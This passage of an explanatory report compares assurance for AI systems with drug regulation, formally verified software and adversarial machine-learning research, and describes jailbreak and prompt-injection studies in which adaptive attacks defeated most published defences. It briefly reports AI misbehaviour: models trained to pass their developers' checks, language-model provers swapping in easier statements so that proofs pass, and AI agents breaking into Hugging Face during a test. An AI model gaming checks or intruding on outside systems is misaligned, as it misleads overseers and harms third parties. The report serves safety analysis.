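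Critics of the FDA add that its incentives favour delay, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and may hire lawyers, whereas people who die for lack of a good one usually never learn that it existed.

This calculation assumes that the drug works. Doctors gave encainide and flecainide to the same kind of patient on a theory they found just as convincing, and each year of withholding those drugs until a proper trial would have saved lives. Delay therefore does the most harm when there is already good evidence of a large benefit. ICH E1 accordingly recommends studying more patients when the benefit is small or uncertain, or when the drug is given to healthy people.

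Medicine also gives mechanisms more weight when trials are impossible. In February 2026 the FDA published draft guidance for treatments aimed at a known genetic cause, where there may be too few patients for a randomised trial. According to BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions*, such a treatment could be approved based on evidence that it reaches its biological target and signs that patients improve. The same month, FDA leaders signalled that one good trial with supporting evidence would become the default for approving all drugs, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

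### How an AI system differs from a drug

A drug such as flecainide has the same chemistry whether or not researchers count deaths in its trial, but training can teach an AI model to pass the checks its developer uses. The closest thing to this optimization pressure in medicine comes from companies, which influenced the choice of test in Holman's account. Regulators can respond by setting the test themselves.

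Patients also resemble trial participants more closely than people attacking an AI system resemble its testers. Drug abuse is the exception. People crushed tablets of the opioid OxyContin to defeat its slow-release design, and trials in which patients swallowed the tablets whole could not show how dangerous crushing them would be.

Regulators and companies can stop the use of a drug. The FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* lists the agency's powers after approval, which include requesting a withdrawal. Rofecoxib was on sale for five years, but once Merck withdrew it, the extra heart attacks it caused could largely stop. A developer can withdraw a hosted model just as quickly, but not one whose weights it has published.

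AI developers can run millions of tests without endangering a patient, and they can borrow medicine's most useful tool, the comparison group. If a chatbot's advice leads some users to neglect an illness, the harm may not show in its service record, because people neglect illnesses anyway. Encainide's harm was hidden in the early data in the same way. A developer could check for such harm by giving a new feature to a random half of its users and seeing whether they fared worse than the rest.

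The harm from a drug falls mostly on the people who take it, who also stand to benefit and whose doctors can warn them. Some drugs harm others too, as when antibiotics breed resistant bacteria, but for propranolol the comparison is between lives saved and lives lost within one group of patients. AI systems can harm people who never used them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no part in the test, and the benefits of releasing a model to its users would not have compensated that company.

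## Does formally verified software resist attackers better than tested software?

Software security offers the most direct evidence on whether a proof holds up better than testing when someone is searching for failures, because the field constantly deals with adversaries and developers have formally proved a few programs correct. Medicine and aviation offer less direct evidence because patients rarely try to defeat the drugs they take, and aviation handles deliberate attacks separately from ordinary failures.

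### Failed break-ins and finished proofs

The usual way to test security is a penetration test. The owner of a system hires a team to try to break in, and they agree on how much time and starting access the team gets. A successful break-in proves that the system has a hole, but a failed attempt shows only that this team could not get in with that much time and access.

Surviving a red team's attack is weak evidence that software is secure if the real attackers will try harder, and the same is true of chatbots. Suppose a team attacks for 6 weeks without success, and equally skilled attackers will later spend 60 weeks. Suppose also that success is equally likely in every week of effort. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for clean runs, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the system a chance of 6/(6 + 60), or about 9%, of surviving the longer attack. The real chance may be much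 higher or lower, and 6 weeks without a successful attack is too little evidence to tell which.

Unlike testing, a proof shows that the code meets its specification on every input, as long as certain assumptions hold. This guarantee does not depend on the attacker's budget. To succeed, an attacker has to find a false assumption or a harm that the specification permits.

### The seL4 microkernel

An operating system's kernel controls the machine's memory and what every other program can access, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a proof about a microkernel called seL4, which had about 8,700 lines of C code.

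Klein (2009) describes the property as functional correctness, which means that the C code does only what its specification allows. The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification states what each operation does, an executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code adds the remaining detail. The team proved that each lower level "refines" the one above it.

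To prove refinement, one defines a relation R that matches states of the lower description with states of the upper one. One must then show that if R matches a lower state s with an upper state σ, and the lower description can go from s to s′ in one step, the upper description can move from σ to some state σ′ that R matches with s′. If this holds for every kind of step, then from any matched pair of states, the upper description can keep matching the lower one over any number of steps.

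The proof places no limits on what programs running on the kernel may do, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. According to Klein, as long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or loop forever, and no request from a program can subvert it, however malformed. This is a worst-case guarantee over too many inputs to test one by one.

It was expensive. The whole proof runs to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C.

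| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel, including a prototype | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse | 9 |
| The proof of seL4 itself | 11 |
| Klein's estimate for the proof of a similar new kernel | 6 |

Most of the labour went into more than 150 invariants, facts that every operation must preserve. For example, any reference the kernel might use must point to a valid object of the right type. Klein argues that the cost compares well with that of conventional certification. By an industry rule of thumb, a high grade under the Common Criteria, an international security scheme, costs $10,000 per line of code, which would be $87 million for seL4. Klein thinks this certification would provide far less assurance.

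Verification also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered before it began in earnest. Nobody had tested the code systematically first, so testing would have caught some of the 144. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, around half of them connected with bugs in the design or algorithms. These bugs included missing checks on user input, which attackers commonly look for.

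### What the seL4 proof assumed

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler (the program that turns C into machine instructions), the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel were all correct. Klein also accepts that, as a cynic might say, the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. He replies that the specification is a third the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, and is easier to reason about.

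Some of the assumptions no longer apply. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output on supported processors, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Researchers have also built on the proof of functional correctness to prove security properties. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe two in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Integrity means that no component can change data without permission, and confidentiality means that none can learn about another without permission.

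The confidentiality proof has an important gap, because its model of the hardware does not include time. Programs that share a processor can sometimes infer each other's secrets from how long operations take. When the proof was new, NICTA (2013), the research institute where the team worked, listed this limit along with two restrictions on how hardware devices could interact with the kernel. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that leaked data in a related way. A proof about kernel code could not have excluded these flaws without a much more detailed model of the chips.

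The seL4 project acknowledges that its hardware model misses some channels that can leak information, and that proofs of this kind "can never be absolute". The theorem is still true, but someone who reads only its conclusion will think secrets are safer than they are. The proof does come with a list of assumptions, which a penetration test doesn't produce, and testers can use that list to decide where to look.

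### A helicopter under attack

In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a red team of professional penetration testers attack Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. According to Klein and colleagues, the team gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt the software under DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In February 2017 the red team attacked again while the helicopter was flying over Arizona with, by DARPA's account, two test pilots aboard.

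The helicopter's flight computer flies it, and its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The mission software was originally a single Linux application. Boeing's engineers, most of them not specialists in verification, put seL4 underneath, split the application into isolated partitions, and rewrote the critical ones. They left the camera software on Linux and expected it to have vulnerabilities.

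For the flight, the red team had all the code and documentation, as well as full administrator control of the camera partition, as though it had already broken in. In one exercise the team had six weeks with the aircraft, according to *DARPA perfects hacker-proof computer code*, a press article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The attackers could have sent false data to the mission software, but they could not get out of the partition, and the helicopter flew its course safely.

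The comparison between 2013 and 2017 does not isolate the effect of the proof, because the engineers also redesigned the system. Dividing the software into partitions on a well-tested but unverified kernel might have stopped the same team. The proof gives a reason to expect other teams would fail too, since escaping the partition through the kernel would require breaking one of the proof's assumptions.

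Much of the system also had no proof. The engineers wrote the new critical components in a language that rules out some kinds of crash, but they did not prove that these components did the right thing. The networking code was ordinary C, and the mission software had to check the camera's data for itself. Klein and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the design, and they excluded jamming of the radio link. The argument connecting the separate theorems to the safety of the whole helicopter remained informal, with a few proofs at the points where it needed them most.

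In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Kathleen Fisher, who founded the programme, reports proofs of some system-wide properties, including memory safety. In a follow-on project, Collins Aerospace supplies mission software for uncrewed aircraft, and by 2025 it had completed an initial integration of seL4 (Collins Aerospace, 2025).

### Where the bugs are in verified software

One red team and one helicopter make a small sample. Two studies looked for bugs in verified software more systematically.

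*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. Each program had only one correct output, so a compiler whose result differed from the rest almost certainly had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

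One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developer had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code in the "front end", an early stage that the proof did not cover. Two more came from a mistake in CompCert's formal description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. In response, the developer extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the new version and found no wrong code, whereas Csmith had found such errors in each commercial compiler within a few hours. Csmith found bugs in the optimizing stages of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's.

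Testing also improved the unverified compilers. The developers of LLVM, a widely used compiler, fixed bugs that Csmith reported. By version 2.8, LLVM produced wrong code for about 2 in every million Csmith programs, down from about 2,500 two versions earlier. But these rates cover only the kinds of programs Csmith tends to generate, which at the time included no floating-point arithmetic or text strings. An attacker looking for code that LLVM mistranslates is not limited to those programs. The six CPU-years of testing that found no wrong-code errors in CompCert have the same limitation, but CompCert also has a proof.

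Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers, using protocols that are notoriously hard to get right. Over more than eight months, the team read the code, tested it and searched specifically for protocol errors, and found 16 bugs.

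| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported any program as verified if the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | The same request could take effect twice |
| Proved protocols | 0 | – |

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported over one year in four unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and each system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users.

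They attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate its specification only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or tools that hides it. The connecting code, only a few hundred lines long, has no such protection, and one of its bugs allowed a client's input to insert extra commands.

### An objection from 1979

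Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that verification would not give software the kind of assurance that proofs give mathematics. In their view, mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, teach it, use it and find its mistakes, but nobody would read a proof about a program because it is long and dull. They also argued that the specification of a real program would be about as complicated as the program, and that programs change too often for their proofs to keep up.

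The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from its axioms or does not, and that a vote cannot settle which. This is true, but it does not explain how anyone would know that a 200,000-line proof is right. Machine checking has turned out to be the better reply. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculates that the seL4 proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. No person needs to read them because a small, heavily used program checks every step.

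The objection holds up better for specifications, which people still have to read. Fonseca and colleagues reported that one system's specification allowed a request to take effect twice. The system's developers did not consider this a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had specified. What the specification allowed had not been obvious to Fonseca and colleagues either. The social process exists to settle this sort of disagreement among experts over a short document.

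The worry about change also has some force, because not all of seL4's proofs hold on every processor and configuration, according to the project's own list. The timing leaks illustrate an objection that the philosopher James Fetzer raised in 1988, that a proof concerns an abstract machine and cannot guarantee what a physical one will do.

Lipton's own blog later passed on a reader's quotation about the bugs that Csmith could not find in CompCert (*A clever way to find compiler bugs*, 2019). Verified components have also reached commercial use. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof assistant, describes an Amazon data-privacy service that relies on more than 12,000 lines of proof. Amazon generates the deployed code with a custom tool, which users must trust. But *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reported considerable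 disagreement over whether verification is practical beyond a few expensive projects.

### AI systems as attackers

AI systems have recently made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used its Claude model to find a vulnerability that had been in the Linux kernel for 23 years, according to the software company Red Hat. Callahan reports that the security firm Qualys, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found another that had gone unnoticed for nine years. Testing and use had revealed neither flaw, even though Linux is among the most closely examined programs.

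AI searches can also miss flaws or report ones that maintainers reject. Mythos reviewed a section of the Linux kernel and found one flaw, and a human researcher then found a related one that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine (Notebookcheck). Mythos also examined curl, a data-transfer program that runs on most phones, and reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Curl's maintainers accepted only one, of low severity, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

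Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, reports that the curl project has since confirmed 12 more vulnerabilities. Fort has a commercial interest, since AISLE is a rival system for finding flaws, and some of the 12 may be in new code. Still, this is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic about the six-week penetration test. An unsuccessful search by a strong attacker is weak evidence of what a different attacker will find a few months later.

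There is less evidence so far about AI attacks on verified code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the most informative case, an experiment from April 2026. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a standard data compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation so that the attacker would not give up early, then set a Claude agent to look for flaws. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program on 105 million inputs.

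It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. This flaw affected every version of Lean to date. It also found that a small malicious file could crash the part of the program that reads archives, which nobody had verified. As in the earlier studies, both bugs were in code the proofs didn't cover.

The experiment does not show that the proofs were responsible for the result, because the Lean language prevents most memory errors even without proofs. One of the main theorems is also weaker than it may appear. It states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would satisfy this, so the other proofs about the compression format matter. The theorem also covers decompression only for files that the program itself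 compressed, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

### AI systems as proof writers

The same experiment suggests that proofs are becoming much easier to produce, since the agents wrote both the library and its proofs on their own. In *Using algebra and LLMs to verify a flight-plan bug fix in Lean*, jameshh1 describes trying to verify a fix for the bug behind the UK's 2023 air traffic control failure. Language models were "excellent at grinding routine proofs" but not very good at specifications, and the work became manageable only once jameshh1 restated the problem algebraically.

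If that division of labour holds generally, a team that wrote every specification by hand but left all the proving to AI might finish a kernel like seL4 in about three person-years instead of 13 or more. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months, and the proof took 11 person-years. The estimate is probably optimistic, because most of the work on seL4 went into finding invariants, which was not routine. A compression library is also a much easier subject than a kernel, and its format was already well understood.

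Proofs written by language models have a weakness that proofs written by people mostly lacked. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a model may replace the statement it should prove with an easier one, without showing that the two are equivalent. The proof checker accepts the result because the easier statement is true. This is another example of the problem of optimization pressure, since an AI system rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted may find a weak specification or a faulty tool before it finds a real proof. Fonseca and colleagues similarly noted in 2017 that bugs in verification tools matter more if the programmer is an adversary. Such a system could have exploited one tool they described, which approved everything after a crash.

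People therefore still have to read what an AI system has proved, even if they no longer read how.

### What is left to test

Verified software has resisted attack better than tested software wherever the proof applied, and the advantage grows as it becomes easier to search for flaws. If AI multiplies an attacker's effort by a thousand, an old penetration test becomes much weaker evidence of security, but a theorem about the kernel is as strong as before. Attackers will direct the extra effort at the parts the theorem doesn't cover.

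Testers can concentrate on those parts as well. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tools that tests only the boundaries of the proved code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. One tool checks the specification by damaging the program and seeing whether verification fails. When it disabled the code that discards duplicate requests in one system, the damaged program still passed, which exposed the gap in the specification. A developer can run this kind of check on any proof, and it would be especially useful for proofs that an AI system wrote.

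All of this depends on having a specification worth proving. The helicopter's engineers could specify in one sentence that only authenticated commands from the ground station should reach the flight computer. Klein and colleagues caution that their method suits properties that a system's structure can enforce, and helps less when safety depends on how large, complicated components behave. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon uses the channel it is supposed to use, so isolating it from the rest of the machine would not prevent the harm.

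## How have machine-learning defences fared against attackers?

Researchers have attacked and defended neural networks for more than a decade. Much of the early work was on image recognition, where it is easy to say exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as a failure.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a ship or a frog. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trained an ordinary network that labels 95% of them correctly. An attacker can usually make the network mislabel a photograph, for example calling a ship a frog, with changes too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 256.

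The 95% is an average-case figure, whereas the worst-case question is whether the network still answers "ship" for every alteration the rule allows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of defence. Empirical defences have withstood the attacks tried on them, while certified defences come with a guarantee that the answer stays the same for every alteration up to a stated size.

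### Published defences that later failed

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine empirical defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was reported to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network and the defence. Six failed completely, leaving accuracy under attack between 0% and 9%, and a seventh failed partly. All seven had the same weakness, in that they made standard attacks fail without making the network robust.

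The better of the remaining two was adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, about half of what an undefended network scores on unaltered pictures. The protection also weakened when attackers measured the size of a change differently than in training.

Defences kept failing even after testing improved. In 2017 almost nobody who proposed a defence had tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defence. By 2020 nearly everyone had. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Most gave no protection at all. The inventors of 12 of the 13 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did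 not reply. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, and they reported every defence they picked. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that the ideas worked, not that the ideas were worthless.

Developers have reason to worry, because these inventors had attacked their own defences and failed, while outsiders using well-known tools did much better.

Language models have repeated the pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads. The defences were of four types:

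- extra instructions that tell the model to keep to its task
- further training on examples of attacks
- separate filters that screen what goes into or comes out of the model
- hidden checks that an attacker is assumed not to know about.

None of the 12 defences was robust. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against one defence that relied on further training, a fixed list of attacks had reportedly succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks.

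Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A developer who tests only with automated attacks may therefore considerably overestimate its defences.

Across the three studies, 32 of 34 empirical defences failed at least partly. Most were research proposals, so commercial safeguards, which have had far more money and staff, may fail at a different rate. The count does suggest giving little weight to a near-zero attack success rate that only the defence's inventors have measured.

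### A certificate made from noise

Cohen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that no later attacker could overturn. Methods that analyse the network itself had not scaled to realistic image classifiers, so they treated the network as a black box and changed how it is used. Their method, called randomized smoothing, works as follows:

1. Take the picture and make many copies, adding different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ that the developer chooses.
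2. Have the network label every noisy copy.
3. Give the label that wins the most votes as the answer.
4. Use the winner's share of the votes, p, to compute a radius within which the answer cannot change.

When p is above one half, the radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if σ is 0.25 and 97.7% of the noisy copies get the label "ship", then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 0.5. No alteration smaller than 0.5 can then make another label win the vote.

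This holds because altering the picture only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network must give most of the new copies the same label. Cohen and colleagues worked out the least robust network that could have produced the original votes. After an alteration of size d, even that network gives the winning label to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the copies, which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. They also proved that the votes alone are not enough to guarantee a larger radius, because for any bigger alteration some network with the same votes would change its answer.

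The developer cannot compute p exactly, so it labels 100,000 noisy copies and uses a cautious lower estimate, which keeps the chance of certifying too large a radius to at most 0.1%. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the calculation behind the rule of three, at 99.9% confidence instead of the usual 95%, gives an upper limit of about 7 in 100,000 on the share of all possible copies that would get a different label. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ.

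In the trigger phrase example, an adversary could choose inputs from outside the distribution the developer had sampled. Here the developer adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the picture, and the theorem covers every shift the attacker can make within the radius. Behavioural evidence therefore supports a worst-case guarantee for far too many pictures to test. The guarantee requires no understanding of the network, because the theorem holds for any classifier.

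### What the certificate costs

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. Ordinary accuracy is the share it labels correctly when nobody attacks.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
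|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, and noise makes pictures harder to recognize. An ordinary ImageNet classifier that Athalye and colleagues used was 78% accurate, so even at the smallest radius, smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by roughly 11 percentage points.

The radii are also small. A radius of 0.5 would allow an attacker to change 1,000 colour values by about 4 steps each on a 255-step scale, or every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by only about a third of a step.

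Results have improved since. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. They combined an existing network that removes noise with an existing classifier and retrained neither. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), using the same set-up, reports that the classifier's ordinary accuracy without smoothing is 88.6%. The accuracy gap between an unprotected classifier and a certified one has therefore shrunk from about 29 points to about 18. Much of the gain probably comes from better general-purpose networks, which is encouraging because developers build those anyway.

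*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but it uses an easier dataset, CIFAR-10, and a different measure of distance. The method also replaces the network near each picture with a simpler approximation, so the certificate depends on how good that approximation is.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training another network to predict the votes. Answering without a certificate usually needs only 100 noisy copies, which take 0.15 seconds.

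### Why a chatbot has no such radius

The certificate works because someone can define the set it covers, which is every picture within a distance R of the original. If the original shows a ship, so does every picture in the set, so the right answer stays the same. Even for pictures, the set leaves out a lot. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel and usually puts the result far outside the radius.

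A chatbot developer would want the guarantee to cover every message that might draw out instructions for making a toxic gas. Similarity in wording to a known harmful request does not identify those messages. The same request in Swahili may share no words with the English version, and adding the word "not" to a harmful request can make it harmless. A developer might certify that the chatbot will still refuse a particular message after any change of up to five characters, but that guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message.

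Nasr and colleagues similarly note that research on adversarial images had "clean definitions" and strong automatic attacks, while attacks on language models are open-ended and often devised by skilled people, as in computer security. They conclude that tests can never prove a language model's defence robust, and that the best a developer can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

### How long deployed safeguards hold

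Developers of hosted models can limit attackers' budgets and repair the weaknesses they find. *The Attacker Moves Second* does not measure how much this helps, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute's red team tested. In tests of biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to one model, but more than 7 hours and a new attack to break another released six months later. The institute found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the improvement in resistance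 to the effort developers put into safeguards.

Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report the strongest published result for a defence of this kind. Classifiers that use little compute screen all of a chatbot's traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that got full answers to only some of the eight would not count as a success. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a service that receives 10 million questions a day would refuse 5,000 of them.

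Littlewood and Strigini's formula for failure-free operation gives a system that has withstood 1,700 hours of attack an even chance of withstanding another 1,700 hours of equally skilled attack. Users trying to break a popular chatbot can quickly put in those hours between them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By May its red team had also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

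*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, compared four deployed models under the same attacks. It estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI does not regard this result as a certificate of safety, because it tested only a sample of attacks and assumed a low-skilled attacker.

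Layered safeguards can fail together, because an attacker looks for one message that gets past every layer. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past combined filters as well as single ones. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), compares good safeguards to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that aircraft engines mostly fail independently.

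### What a breakable safeguard is worth

A price of $14,000 for a jailbreak would put off most casual attackers, though not a government or a well-funded criminal group. How much protection it gives also depends on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak. If 1,000 people share it before the developer blocks it, each has in effect paid $14. If the developer blocks it after one use, the next attacker must pay the full $14,000.

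Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and US export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier that it says blocks that attack more than 99% of the time. A persistent attacker may still get through, so the classifier should be combined with monitoring that stops people who keep trying.

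Neither monitoring nor repair works for models with published weights. Davies (2025) estimates in *State of Jailbreaks* that these models are about 15 times easier to break than developer-hosted ones. An attacker can also switch to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one careful developer may prevent little harm if a rival's equally capable model costs $58 to break.

The best argument for safeguards that can be broken is that they give defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models keep dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available for longer. It estimates that openly available models lag proprietary ones by four to eight months, so the delay may be about that long. Software companies could use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. The delay helps less with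 knowledge of how to make a weapon, unless governments use it to prepare, for instance by restricting ingredients or stockpiling treatments.

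## How much can be proved about a neural network or the system around it?

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier's answers without examining the network's weights. Verification tools use the weights, and can prove that a small network behaves correctly on every input in a set. When a network is too large for that, some researchers instead try to prove something about the software and machinery around it.

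### Bounding what a network can output

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. In a common design, it outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network takes one number x between −1 and 1. Neuron A outputs x when x is positive, neuron B outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network's output is A + B, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

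Verification tools usually start with bound propagation, which carries limits on each value forward through the network:

1. The simplest version gives each neuron a range. A lies between 0 and 1, and so does B, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This does not prove the claim.
2. A better version bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. A is never more than (x + 1)/2, and B is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels, and the output is at most 1. This proves the claim.
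3. If the lines are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, here x below zero and x above it, and bounds each case separately.

The ranges failed because they allowed A and B to both equal 1, which no input can cause. Splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each neuron is on or off, eventually gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every neuron that might be either. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical tools avoid most of them by splitting only where the lines don't already settle the question.

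### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test problem is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate its table of recommended manoeuvres, which filled about two gigabytes. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five possible pieces of advice, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict".

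In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved several rules about these networks. One is that when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast, the networks they checked never advise "clear of conflict". Testing could not cover every combination of distance, angle and speed in that range. The researchers also found an input on which one network broke a different rule, so the method can find faults as well as rule them out. Some of the proofs took many hours, but newer tools finish most of them in seconds or minutes.

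These proofs cover only the advice. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move, whether the sensors are right and whether anyone follows the advice. On the 737 MAX, the software did what its requirements specified, and the errors were in assumptions about factors like these.

A yearly competition for verification tools has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. That number can mislead, because some of the problems let the attacker change only a few pixels, and a proof about a large network and a very narrow set of inputs may be easier than one about a small network and a wide set. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond what these tools can usefully verify, and warned against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, since rounding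 sometimes causes real errors.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Bound propagation does not use an explanation of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation could make a proof shorter.

Researchers trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, each from a different random starting point. The task was to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 17 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so the researchers could test every one and measure each network's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the copies.

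They then worked out how the networks do the task. A network divides its attention among the numbers it reads, and each number gets about 3.4 times as much as a number one smaller. The network then copies the number it attended to most, which is nearly always the largest.

This explanation makes it possible to check far fewer cases. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences related to them. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation, for example by grouping together all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about them.

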